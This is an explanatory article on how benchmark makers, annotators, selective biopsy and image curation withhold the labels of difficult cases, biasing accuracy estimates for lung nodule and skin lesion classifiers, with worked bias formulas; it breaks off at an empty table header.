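# Classifier evaluation when the labels of difficult cases are withheld: biased accuracy estimates in medical image benchmarks

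## Test sets, reference labels and the ways a label can be missing

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns an image, such as a chest CT scan or a close-up photograph of a mole, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers measure its accuracy on cases whose correct answer they already know. Many cases have no known answer, and these are often the difficult ones, such as a faint nodule that nobody biopsied or a mole on which the dermatologists disagreed. A test set that leaves them out is easier than the mix of cases seen in a clinic, so the accuracy measured on it is biased. The size of the bias, and whether it can be corrected, depend on why the answers are missing.

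### From an image to a score

For a lung nodule, a small spot on a chest CT that may or may not be cancer, a classifier usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of cancer. A threshold, say 0.5, turns that number into a prediction of malignant or benign. Classifying skin lesions works the same way with more classes. *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* (Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues, 2023) uses the dermaMNIST collection in one of its experiments. The collection holds 10,015 skin images in seven conditions, so the classifier produces seven probabilities and predicts the condition with the largest one.

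Developers train the classifier by adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the known answers in a training set. They then evaluate it on a test set, which RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology regulation, defines as data never shown to the training algorithm.

A test case's reference label is the answer counted as correct. For the nodule, it might come from a biopsy, from years of follow-up scans in which the nodule did not grow, or from a panel of radiologists reading the same scan. These sources are not equally reliable. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of software that looks for inflammation around tooth roots, cites a labelling method that detected only 27% of the disease found under the microscope. The arithmetic below concerns absent labels rather than wrong ones, so it treats every existing label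 as correct. A withheld label is any absent reference label, whether nobody obtained it, someone left it blank, or a curator removed it along with its case.

### Four figures from one table

Imagine a test set of 200 nodules, 40 malignant and 160 benign, all with reference labels.

| Reference label | Classifier: malignant | Classifier: benign | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant | 30 | 10 | 40 |
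| Benign | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right (174 of 200, or 87%). Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of malignant nodules that it calls malignant (30 of 40, or 75%). Specificity is the share of benign nodules that it does not call malignant (144 of 160, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of the nodules it calls malignant that are malignant (30 of 46, or 65%).

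With seven skin conditions, the confusion matrix has seven rows and seven columns. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke et al., 2021) describes the usual practice of treating one class at a time, such as melanoma, as positive and all the others as negative. Each condition then has its own sensitivity and specificity, while accuracy remains a single number for the whole matrix.

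Two of the four figures depend on how common the disease is in the test set. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) writes them out in terms of prevalence, the share of cases that are positive:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

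With a prevalence of 20%, the first line gives 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.87, as before. Changing the ratio of malignant to benign cases among the labelled cases therefore changes accuracy and positive predictive value, even if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### Rubin's three kinds of missingness

The standard classification of missing data, based on Donald Rubin's 1976 work, sorts missing values by what their probability of being missing depends on. For labels, the relevant quantity is the labelling probability, the chance that a case of a given kind has a reference label.

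Labels are missing completely at random when every case has the same probability of being labelled. This would happen if a server fault deleted one pathology report in ten, regardless of its content.

Labels are missing at random when the probability of labelling a case depends only on information recorded for every case. Sportisse and colleagues give the example of doctors who are less likely to label poor-quality images. Anyone can check the quality of an image, even if its label is missing.

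Labels are missing not at random in all other situations, where labelling still depends on something unrecorded, often the true class, even after accounting for everything on record. This happens, for example, when doctors prefer to label sick patients first.

The names are poor, and usage has varied. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, list several authors who have complained that "missing at random" describes something that is random only once the observed variables are fixed. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's 1976 paper never mentions "missing completely at random", and that later writers split "missing at random" into two versions. Rubin applied the condition only to the pattern of missing values that actually occurred, while most later authors require it of every pattern that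 could have occurred. Both versions hold when whether a case is labelled depends only on its image.

### Missing at random, and still biased

If radiologists decide whether to label a nodule only by how clearly it stands out on the scan, the labels are missing at random, but accuracy on the labelled cases is still a biased estimate of accuracy on all cases. Suppose 120 of the 200 nodules are clear and 80 are faint, and 20% of each group are cancers, so that the true class is unrelated to which nodules get labelled. The radiologists label all the clear nodules and a random quarter of the faint ones.

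| | All cases | Classifier correct | Labelled | Labelled and correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear nodules | 120 | 114 (95%) | 120 | 114 |
| Faint nodules | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 174 (87%) | 140 | 129 (92%) |

The naive estimate is the accuracy computed on the labelled cases alone, as if they represented all cases. Here it is 92%, five points above the true accuracy. It is too high because faint nodules make up 40% of all cases but only 14% of the labelled ones. The labels themselves are correct, and the 20 labelled faint nodules are a fair sample of the faint nodules.

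Because those 20 are a fair sample, the error can be corrected. Counting each of them four times, since only one in four faint nodules has a label, gives (114 + 60) / 200, or 87% again. The correction uses only observable information, because the images show which nodules are faint and we can count how many of those have labels.

If doctors instead choose which faint nodules to biopsy by asking about smoking, and the answers never reach the dataset, the 20 labelled faint nodules may contain far more cancers than the other 60. Counting each of the 20 four times then only magnifies an unrepresentative sample, and the images and labels may not reveal the problem. Mohan and Pearl call a quantity recoverable if some procedure can estimate it from the incomplete data and converge on the true value as the data grow. Labels missing at random allow this, provided that every kind of case has some chance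 of a label. When labels are missing not at random, some quantities are recoverable, but no method can recover others, however large the sample. Both kinds of missingness cause bias, and they differ mainly in whether observed data can correct it.

Medical statisticians arrived at the same condition through clinical problems. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, on breast cancer diagnosis, sets out a widely used correction by Begg and Greenes. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result and the same imaging and clinical findings, the decision to verify the diagnosis does not depend on whether the disease is present. The naive estimate is called "complete case analysis" in this literature. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, on prostate screening, describes it as omitting every participant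 who did not undergo the reference test.

Much of the confusion probably comes from the word "ignorable", which statisticians attach to data missing at random. Sportisse and colleagues show that, with such data, a model can learn the probability of each class given an image from the labelled cases alone, because among images that look alike the labelled ones are a fair sample. They also note that the average loss (the penalty for each wrong or unsure answer) over labelled cases is unbiased only when labels are missing completely at random. Accuracy is also an average over all the images in the population, so it is distorted if some kinds of image are more likely to be labelled than others. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, say that dropping unlabelled cases from a test set will in general bias the estimate unless labels are missing completely at random.

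In *ICYM2I*, Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) tested this on simulated data, where the true performance is known. They generated 10,000 points with two binary inputs and a label that was a logical function of both. They then hid the second input and the label for about half the points, with a probability that depended only on the first input. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For one of the logical functions, a classifier that used only the first input scored 0.66 on the points with nothing hidden, but its true value was 0.83. A classifier that used only the second input scored 0.93, but its true value was 0.84. Reweighting the complete points changed the two estimates to 0.83 and 0.85. The unweighted estimate can therefore be too low or too high, and it is too high only when the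 labelled cases are easier for that classifier than the unlabelled ones.

The proviso that every kind of case must have some chance of a label matters in practice. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes prostate-specific antigen testing, in which doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. (Verification bias arises when the definitive test goes mainly to patients selected by an earlier result.) The blood level is recorded for everyone, so biopsy results that are missing because of that level alone are missing at random. But if doctors followed the rule without exception, no man below the threshold would have a biopsy result to reweight.

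### Class-dependent missingness

Class-dependent missingness, which Sportisse and colleagues call "self-masked", is one way for labels to be missing not at random, and it is simple enough to have its own theory. The probability that an image is labelled depends only on its true class, so within a class, the labelled images have the same distribution as the unlabelled ones.

If half the benign nodules in the first table lose their labels at random, 40 malignant and 80 benign nodules remain, with 8 false alarms among the benign. Sensitivity is still 75% and specificity still 90%. Accuracy falls from 87% to 85% because malignant nodules, on which this classifier does worse, are now a larger share of the labelled cases. Positive predictive value rises from 65% to 79%. Both changes follow from the formulas above with the new prevalence of one third.

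Selection by difficulty within a class can bias the sensitivity estimate. Suppose the classifier catches 22 of the 24 clear cancers in the second table but only 8 of the 16 faint ones, so its true sensitivity is 75%. With a quarter of the faint nodules labelled, the naive sensitivity is 24 of 28, or 86%. Class-dependent missingness cannot produce that error because it leaves each class with its original mixture of clear and faint cases.

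Missing labels are unusually easy to correct for when missingness depends only on the class. Sportisse and colleagues prove that the full relation between images, classes and labelling can be recovered in this case, even though the labels are missing not at random. Roughly, if the unlabelled members of a class look like the labelled ones, the appearance of the unlabelled images reveals how many belong to each class. The proof does not cover selection within a class, as in the paper's example of sick patients whose radiographs differ in resolution depending on whether they are labelled.

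### Training labels and test labels

Labels can go missing from the training set, from the test set or from both, and the consequences differ.

Missing labels in the training data change the classifier. *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) illustrates how training on a biased sample, rather than the full one, shifts the decision boundary, the line at which a classifier switches from one class to the other. But Lyu, Ahfock and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-supervised Gaussian mixture modelling with a missing-data mechanism in R*, cite a theoretical result that, for two bell-shaped classes with the same spread, a classifier fitted to partly labelled data can have a lower error rate than one fitted to complete labels. The missing labels cluster where the classes overlap, so a model that accounts for which labels are missing gains information about where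 the boundary lies.

Missing test labels affect the estimate of a classifier's performance but leave the classifier itself unchanged. Dervovic and Cashmore study this situation, in which the classifier is finished and all the images are available but some labels are missing, and they consider it overlooked. They also observe that research on semi-supervised learning, which trains classifiers on labelled and unlabelled cases together, generally assumes a fully labelled test set. Such experiments can show how much withholding training labels harms a classifier, but they do not directly measure how wrong a published score would be if test labels were withheld too.

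Many benchmarks probably lack difficult cases in both the training and test sets, because both come from a random split of the same pool of labelled cases. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development guiding principles*, which the UK government publishes, recommends the usual safeguard of keeping training and test sets independent. This prevents testing on training patients from inflating a classifier's score, but two independent sets can still lack the same faint nodules. Choi and colleagues therefore reweight twice, once so that the classifier learns from the full population and once so that the score measures its performance on that population.

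### Difficult for a reader, difficult for a model

"Difficult" has so far meant faint, but researchers also measure difficulty in other ways. Lyu and colleagues use two measures on 76 colonoscopy videos of intestinal lesions. The first is disagreement among seven endoscopists, four experts and three beginners, who judged from each video whether the lesion needed removal. Lyu and colleagues kept the reference label where all seven agreed and treated it as missing otherwise. The second is the entropy of the model's class probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is high when the model spreads probability evenly across the classes. With two classes and natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for an even split and about 0.20 for a split of 95 to 5.

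The lesions that divided the endoscopists tended to lie where the model's classes overlap, but not all of them did. The endoscopists watched whole videos, while the model had only four numerical features from each. Those features may omit something that made a lesion hard for the panel. If so, labels that are missing at random given the video are not missing at random given the features. Entropy also measures a model's doubt rather than its error, since a model can assign 95% probability to the wrong class.

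Missing test labels bias the naive accuracy when the classifier's error rate differs between labelled and unlabelled cases. If labels are missing where readers disagree, but the classifier errs about as often on those cases as on the rest, the naive accuracy stays close to the true accuracy however many labels are missing.

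## How difficult cases lose their labels in medical image collections

Reference labels go missing because of decisions people make. A researcher who assembles a benchmark may drop ambiguous cases, an annotator may leave an unclear image blank, a doctor may decide against a biopsy, and a curator may throw out blurred pictures. Each decision removes a different set of cases, and only some of these decisions leave a record that someone could use to find the missing images.

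### Benchmark makers drop ambiguous cases

The best-documented example is LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans from seven institutions that developers have used to test lung nodule classifiers for over a decade. *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2021) describes how up to four radiologists read each scan. Working alone, each radiologist first marked every suspicious spot as a non-nodule, a nodule under 3 mm or a nodule of 3 mm or more. They outlined the larger nodules and scored them on nine characteristics, including malignancy and subtlety (how easy the nodule is to detect, from 1 for extremely subtle to 5 for obvious). Each radiologist then saw the others' anonymized marks and could revise their own, but they did not have to reach agreement.

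The malignancy score runs from 1 (highly unlikely to be cancer) to 5 (highly suspicious), and 3 means indeterminate. Few of the patients have a recorded diagnosis, so most researchers use these scores as reference labels. They call a nodule benign if it scores below 3 and malignant if it scores above 3, and most discard nodules that score 3.

*Diagnose Like a Radiologist* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) labelled nodules by the median of the readers' scores, which gave 1,301 benign, 612 uncertain and 644 malignant. It excluded the uncertain nodules, about a quarter of the total, and reported an accuracy of 95.36% on the rest. Six earlier models in its comparison, published between 2015 and 2019, used the same 1,301 benign and 644 malignant nodules. This makes the exclusion hard to abandon, because a developer who kept the uncertain nodules would have no earlier scores to compare with.

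The number of cases lost depends on how the scores are combined and which values count as indeterminate. Qin and colleagues averaged the scores, which left 949 of their 2,505 nodules uncertain. Nazarov, Gharib and Zazoul (2026), in *From Slices to Volumes*, used the median and also counted 2.5 as indeterminate.

| | Middle group | Nodules in it | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | Median score of 3 | 612 of 2,557 (24%) | Excluded |
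| Qin and colleagues | Mean score of 3 | 949 of 2,505 (38%) | Excluded |
| Nazarov and colleagues | Median score of 2.5 to 3 | 1,226 of 2,654 (46%) | Kept as a third class |

A nodule scored 2, 3, 3 and 5 has a median of 3 and a mean of 3.25, so Zhao and colleagues would drop it and Qin and colleagues would call it malignant. Qin and colleagues write that counts also differ between studies because the archive has updated the collection several times and researchers read its annotation files with different software.

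Qin and colleagues also tabulated the characteristics of the uncertain nodules, which average 7.5 mm in diameter, against 7.0 mm for the benign nodules and 14.5 mm for the malignant ones. Excluding the uncertain nodules from a test set removes 42% of all nodules up to 10 mm across but only 9% of those above 20 mm. For the 1,556 nodules that remain, a rule based on size alone, which classifies everything above 10 mm as malignant, would agree with the radiologists' labels on 1,334, or 86%. The same rule would classify 85% of the uncertain nodules as benign, and most of those nodules have no diagnosis to check the result against.

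Excluding nodules with a mean malignancy score of 3 removes those that radiologists found indeterminate, but not those on which they disagreed most. Qin and colleagues found that the average gap between pairs of readers' scores was 0.77 points for uncertain nodules, 0.78 for benign ones and 1.05 for malignant ones. A mean of 3 could come from two readers who chose 1 and two who chose 5, but evidently it more often comes from readers who all chose something near 3.

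Other rules also remove the disputed nodules. *Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification* (Tripodi, De Rosis and Rezaeiravesh, September 2026) left out every nodule with an average score between 2.5 and 3.5. It also required annotations from all four radiologists, which removes any nodule that one of the four missed or measured at under 3 mm. Only 809 nodules remained, 47% of them malignant, compared with 33% in the selection by Zhao and colleagues. The paper is about training classifiers to give accurate estimates of their own uncertainty, but its LIDC-IDRI test set lacks the nodules about which the radiologists were least certain.

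In another September 2026 paper, *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment*, Narayanan also excluded the middle score, but warned that the exclusion "should not be interpreted as improving clinical reliability", because indeterminate cases matter in real clinics. Narayanan dropped individual ratings of 3 rather than whole nodules, so a nodule that one reader scored 2 and another scored 4 can appear in the test set as both low-risk and high-risk. Even with the 3s removed, the better of the two models reached an area under the ROC curve of only 0.558, where guessing gives 0.5.

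Some researchers keep the middle group, the indeterminate nodules. *Computer-aided detection (CADe) and diagnosis (CADx) system for lung cancer* describes a system whose developers kept 323 indeterminate nodules among 1,109. In the October 2026 paper by Nazarov and colleagues, the middle group is the largest of the three classes. The paper also lists three nodule classifiers, two from 2025 and one from 2026, whose developers left the group out.

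Many users of ready-made benchmarks never see the decision to exclude difficult cases. NoduleMNIST3D contains 1,633 LIDC-IDRI nodules, each shrunk to 28 × 28 × 28 points. It belongs to a family of small datasets that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) designed for people without medical training and described in *MedMNIST v2*. They put malignancy levels 1 and 2 in the negative class and levels 4 and 5 in the positive class. They excluded level 3, the indeterminate nodules, before dividing the rest into 1,158 training, 165 validation and 310 test nodules. As a result, both the training set and the test set lack indeterminate nodules.

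Yang and colleagues say they merged or deleted classes when a task seemed too difficult on such small images. For this reason, they dropped segmental fractures, one of the four clinical types, from their rib fracture dataset. The difficulty here comes from shrinking the images, and a radiologist with the full scan may have no trouble identifying a segmental fracture.

Images can also be excluded because the patient has other diseases. *NoduLoCC2026* (2026), a contest in finding nodules on chest X-rays, drew some of its training images from a large public collection. It kept only those that were strictly normal or labelled with nodules alone, so that other conditions would not resemble or hide a nodule. Those training images would therefore leave out harder cases, such as a patient with both pneumonia and a nodule.

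Organisers can also leave ambiguous findings in the images but not score them. LUNA16, a nodule detection challenge built on LIDC-IDRI scans, does not count a program's marks on such findings as false alarms. Bodard, Baudot and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Size and Growth*, argue that this inflates measured performance. Most of them work for Median Technologies, whose detector did slightly worse on LUNA16 than a rival, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

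### Why benchmark makers exclude them

Label noise is the usual reason for excluding the 3s, and a good one. Most of these nodules have no confirmed diagnosis, so there is no reliable label to score a classifier against. If someone labeled the 612 uncertain nodules in Zhao and colleagues' count benign or malignant by tossing a coin, a classifier that was right about every nodule would agree with only about half of those labels, and its measured accuracy on all 2,557 would be about 88%. Excluding the nodules avoids that error. The resulting figure is a fair estimate for nodules that radiologists can classify as benign or malignant, and is misleading only when read as an estimate for all nodules.

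Even the remaining labels are radiologists' opinions, which Qin and colleagues call proxies for the truth. A classifier that scores 95% against them has matched the radiologists' impressions, but has not necessarily detected cancer in 95% of cases.

The excluded nodules are easy to find because The Cancer Imaging Archive publishes the LIDC-IDRI scans with their annotations. The radiologists' recorded scores determine which nodules are excluded, so the labels are missing at random given the scores. But nodules with a score of 3 have zero probability of being labelled, so evaluating a classifier on them requires new reference labels.

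A larger group of nodules is lost earlier, and researchers discuss it less. Nazarov and colleagues found 7,385 nodules in the annotation files, of which only 2,672 had a malignancy rating. Most of the other 4,713 are probably under 3 mm, because the radiologists recorded only the position of nodules that small. *NoduLoCC2026* notes that such nodules are harmless in most cases. Their absence therefore matters more for a program that finds nodules than for one that rates their malignancy.

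### Annotators leave unclear cases blank

Sometimes labels are missing before anyone builds a benchmark. *Estimation of Classification Rules from Partially Classified Data* (McLachlan and Ahfock, 2020) gives the example of doctors who sort MRI scans into "tumour present", "no tumour present" and "unknown". The unknown scans are presumably those without clear evidence either way, in the region where the two classes overlap.

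The same two statisticians had tested this idea on three real datasets in an earlier paper, *On missing label patterns in semi-supervised learning* (Ahfock and McLachlan, 2019). The first holds measurements of three fluorescent markers on 11,792 cells. Experts had sorted the cells into four groups by drawing boundaries, called gates, on plots of the measurements, and had left 333 cells outside every group. The second holds recordings of fetal heart rate and contractions that three obstetricians had classed as normal, suspect or pathological. Ahfock and McLachlan took a subset of 670 recordings and treated the 268 suspect ones as unlabelled. The third holds 152 records from colonoscopy videos of intestinal lesions, which seven doctors had judged benign or malignant. Ahfock and McLachlan kept the panel's label only where at least six doctors agreed, which left 24 records unlabelled.

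To measure difficulty, they fitted each dataset with a statistical model that gives every class its own distribution of measurements. They used the model's class probabilities for each case to compute its entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Most entropies were close to zero, so they spread the values out by comparing cases on the scale log(e / (1 − e)), where e is a case's entropy as a share of the maximum. The table shows their averages converted back into shares of the maximum.

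| Dataset | Unlabelled | Typical entropy, labelled | Typical entropy, unlabelled | Chance that an unlabelled case has the higher entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cells | 333 of 11,792 | 0.4% | 37% | 94% |
| Fetal recordings | 268 of 670 | 0.8% | 13% | 78% |
| Colonoscopy | 24 of 152 | 9% | 45% | 67% |

The last column, derived from Ahfock and McLachlan's rank test, gives the chance that a random unlabelled case is more difficult than a random labelled one. A value of 50% would mean no relation between difficulty and missing labels. All three differences were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one in the colonoscopy data about four times in a thousand, and far more rarely in the other two datasets.

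The evidence is weaker than it appears from these figures. Only the cell data contain labels that experts actually left blank, and those experts drew their gates on the same three markers that the model used, so cells outside the gates were bound to lie near the borders between groups. In the fetal data, "suspect" is itself a judgement that a recording is between normal and pathological, so it is unsurprising that those recordings fell between the other two groups. Ahfock and McLachlan also restricted the fetal data to the four signal patterns that contained most of the suspect recordings. The colonoscopy result is probably the most informative because the doctors saw more than the model did, as in the study by Lyu and colleagues, but it rests on 24 unlabelled records and is the weakest of the three.

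The unlabelled cases were also not always difficult for the model. The suspect fetal recordings typically had an entropy of 13% of the maximum, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for one class. The model's predictions were less certain for the recordings that the obstetricians doubted, but still far more certain than the obstetricians' own judgements.

Ahfock and McLachlan assume that whether a case is labelled depends only on its recorded features, which makes the labels missing at random. They still call the pattern "non-ignorable", which many readers would take to mean missing not at random, because it violates a second condition in Rubin's theory. This condition, distinctness, requires the parameters that govern which labels are missing to be separate from those that describe the classes. It fails when annotators skip cases near a class boundary. A training method that ignores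 the missing labels then still gives valid estimates, but it wastes information about the boundary. "Non-ignorable" in this sense is about how efficiently a classifier learns, not whether its measured accuracy on labelled test cases is biased.

Blank labels are usually easy to find, because the image stays in the file with an empty field beside it. The colonoscopy dataset also includes a diagnosis based on tissue analysis for every record, so a researcher could test a classifier directly on the 24 lesions the panel disagreed about.

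### Doctors biopsy selectively

In the skin lesion collection HAM10000, the choice of reference test determined which lesions got a label. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler describe the collection in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (2018). They gathered 10,015 close-up photographs from a university hospital in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, and accepted four kinds of reference label.

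Pathology, the examination of removed tissue under a microscope, supplied 53.3% of the labels. These labels over-represent lesions that looked suspicious enough for a doctor to remove. Such lesions include benign ones such as lichen planus-like keratoses, which doctors often biopsy or remove because they can resemble melanoma.

The other 46.7% came from follow-up, expert consensus and confocal microscopy, and Tschandl and colleagues do not give the share of each. They used follow-up only for nevi (ordinary moles), accepting a nevus as benign if it had not changed over three visits or a year and a half. The Vienna clinic mostly monitors atypical nevi in high-risk patients, along with a few inconspicuous ones chosen at random, so follow-up favours moles that look odd and stay the same. Expert consensus was used for typical benign lesions, and only if two of the paper's authors independently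 gave the same unequivocal diagnosis. Many of these photographs were teaching images. Some benign keratoses on the face were confirmed with confocal microscopy, which images living skin at nearly the level of single cells.

The mix of labels differs sharply between the four series of images that make up the collection.

| Series | Images | Confirmed by pathology | Melanomas | Nevi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
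| Queensland practice | 2,259 | 100% | 15% | 36% |
| Vienna, old photographic slides | 439 | 100% | 15% | 80% |
| Vienna, current database | 3,363 | 77.1% | 20% | 54% |
| Vienna, mole monitoring | 3,954 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 94% |
| HAM10000 | 10,015 | 53.3% | 11% | 67% |

Under these rules, a melanoma could be included only through pathology, while a benign lesion could be included in four ways. A worrying-looking lesion that nobody removed or monitored for long enough could not be included. Any clinic has such lesions, for instance when a patient declines surgery or does not return, and they are likely to be harder to classify than the typical benign lesions that two experts recognised immediately.

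Pathology did not settle every case either. Tschandl and colleagues excluded cases with ambiguous reports, such as those in which the pathologist favoured a nevus but could not rule out an early melanoma. They also excluded lesions without any pigment, which include a colourless form of melanoma. They extracted 36,802 images with a matching pathology report from the Queensland practice and kept 2,259. Many of the rest were overview photographs or close-ups taken without a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Tschandl and colleagues do not say how many cases each rule removed, so nobody outside the project can tell how many of the discarded images showed ambiguous lesions.

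Older skin collections used biopsy even more selectively. PH2 has pathology for 41 of its 200 images (20.5%), and Tschandl and colleagues note that the pathology covers the 40 melanomas but not most of the nevi. The ISIC archive, the main public source of such photographs, held 13,786 images in February 2018, of which 26.3% had pathological confirmation. About 94% of the archive's images showed melanomas or nevi. HAM10000 was then added to the archive and served as training data for the 2018 ISIC challenge. If none of its images were already there, it raised the confirmed share to about 38%.

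Yang and colleagues also turned HAM10000 into a benchmark, DermaMNIST, by shrinking the images to 28 × 28 pixels and dividing them into 7,007 for training, 1,003 for validation and 2,005 for testing. They dropped no lesions, but any cases missing from HAM10000 are also missing from DermaMNIST.

Selective diagnosis affects LIDC-IDRI too. Qin and colleagues identified 113 patients with a definite diagnosis, based on a biopsy, surgery, two years of stable scans, or how the disease progressed or responded. These patients had 339 nodules, and 258 (76%) belonged to patients with cancer. Radiologists scored only 20% of the collection's 2,505 nodules as malignant. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 258 include every nodule in a patient with cancer, even harmless ones. Still, a gap this wide suggests that the patients with a known diagnosis were much sicker than the rest.

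Doctors deciding on a biopsy also consider whether the mole has changed, whether a parent had melanoma and what the patient wants, none of which HAM10000's photographs show. Labels that depend on biopsy are therefore often "missing not at random". The missingness also depends on more than class, because benign lesions that doctors removed tend to look more alarming than those that two experts judged benign by eye.

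### Curators remove unreadable images

Curators may also exclude an image for poor quality, even when its diagnosis is known. Tschandl and colleagues checked every HAM10000 image by hand and removed those that were out of focus, were obscured by bubbles in the gel that dermatologists spread on the skin, or showed small lesions at too low a magnification. They corrected the colour and brightness of some underexposed or tinted images but deliberately left body hair in place. They note that the resulting images may differ from those that real users would submit, particularly users without medical training.

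CT collections have a similar filter. The LIDC-IDRI scans consist of slices between 0.6 and 5 mm thick, and Tripodi and colleagues dropped the scans with slices thicker than 3 mm. A small nodule may appear in only one or two slices of such a scan, which makes its shape hard to judge. Radiologists at a hospital with an older scanning protocol would still have to read scans like these.

Labels that disappear because of image quality alone are missing at random as long as the poor images stay in the dataset. If the curator deletes those images, nobody can count them or estimate how much weight the remaining poor images should carry. Image quality may also be related to disease. For example, breathless patients are more likely to move during a scan, and breathlessness is more common in people with serious lung disease, so deleting blurred scans could reduce the share of sick patients in the dataset.

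### Missingness and recovery by route

| How the label is lost | Kind of missingness | Can others recover the excluded images? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A benchmark maker drops ambiguous cases | At random given the readers' scores, but with no labelled cases at the dropped scores | Yes for LIDC-IDRI, whose scans and scores are public; no for HAM10000's ambiguous pathology reports |
| An annotator leaves an unclear case blank | At random if the annotator used only the recorded data; otherwise possibly not at random | Usually, because the image stays in the file |
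| A doctor decides against a biopsy | Often not at random, because the decision draws on unrecorded history and symptoms | Yes for LIDC-IDRI, where the scans remain without a diagnosis; no for HAM10000, which omits lesions without an accepted label |
| A curator removes an unreadable image | At random if quality alone decides and the dataset keeps a record of it | Yes for thick-slice LIDC-IDRI scans; no for HAM10000's blurred photographs |

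## How withheld labels change accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Whatever the reason for the missing labels, the error in naive accuracy depends on the fraction of cases that lack a label and on how much better or worse the classifier does on those cases than on the labelled ones. The same is true of sensitivity among positive cases and specificity among negative cases.

### The bias formula

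Let f be the share of test cases that have a reference label, A₁ the classifier's accuracy on those cases and A₀ its accuracy on the rest. The true accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

true accuracy = f × A₁ + (1 − f) × A₀

The naive estimate is A₁. Subtracting the true accuracy from it gives

bias = (1 − f) × (A₁ − A₀)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 lung nodules, 600 are obvious (a subtlety score of 4 or 5) and 400 are subtle (1 to 3). A classifier gets 95% of the obvious nodules and 70% of the subtle ones right, so its true accuracy is 85%. An obvious nodule has a 0.9 probability of being labelled, and a subtle one has a probability of 0.1.

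| | All | Correct | Labelled | Labelled and correct | Unlabelled | Unlabelled and correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious | 600 | 570 | 540 | 513 | 60 | 57 |
| Subtle | 400 | 280 | 40 | 28 | 360 | 252 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 (85.0%) | 580 | 541 (93.3%) | 420 | 309 (73.6%) |

The naive accuracy is 541/580, or 93.3%, which is 8.3 points above the true 85%. The formula gives the same excess, 0.42 × (93.3 − 73.6) = 8.3 points. These counts are averages, and chance would move the naive figure by a point or so in any one dataset. The whole error arises because subtle nodules make up 40% of all cases but only 7% of the labelled ones. Someone who knew the two labelling probabilities could recover the 85% by weighting the labelled cases.

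Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an equivalent formula for the average of any quantity over an incomplete sample, with opinion polls in mind. Give each case a 1 if it has a label and a 0 if not, and a second 1 or 0 for whether the classifier is right about it. Then

bias = covariance of the two indicators / f

The covariance is the share of cases that are both labelled and correct, minus the share labelled times the share correct. Here that is 0.541 − 0.58 × 0.85 = 0.048, and dividing by 0.58 gives 0.083 again. Meng stresses that the identity is exact and assumes nothing about how the records came to exist, so it holds whether labels are missing at random, missing not at random or removed by a fixed rule.

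With only two levels of difficulty, and labelling that depends on nothing else, the covariance is itself a simple product:

covariance = share obvious × share subtle × difference in labelling probability × difference in accuracy

or 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.048. If either difference is zero, the bias is zero. A classifier that did equally well on subtle and obvious nodules would get a fair score from this test set even with 420 labels missing.

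### Why a larger test set does not help

The formula does not include the number of cases. If the collection grew to 100,000 nodules with the same labelling probabilities, 58,000 would have labels and the naive accuracy would still be 93.3%. The usual 95% confidence interval would narrow from 91.2–95.3% to 93.1–93.5%, but neither interval contains the true accuracy of 85%. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

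One way to express the damage is to ask how small a random sample would be equally accurate. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, give Meng's approximation for this effective sample size:

effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity of interest. Meng's own example was the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between reporting a voting preference and supporting Donald Trump was only about −0.005, yet it made 2.3 million responses about as accurate as a random sample of 400. For the nodules, the correlation between having a label and being classified correctly is 0.27, and the effective sample size is about 19. Someone who picked 19 nodules at random and established the truth about each would, on average, get as close to the real accuracy as someone who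 used all 580 labelled ones.

That calculation requires knowing ρ, and Kawano and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate ρ from the selected sample without further information or assumptions. The same is true of A₀ in the first formula. Without assumptions about the 420 unlabelled nodules, the true accuracy could be from 54% to 96%.

### Changing the gap and the labelling probabilities

In every row below, 600 nodules are obvious, 400 are subtle and the classifier gets 95% of the obvious ones right.

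| Accuracy on subtle nodules | Labelling probability (obvious, subtle) | Labelled | True accuracy | Naive accuracy | Bias (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
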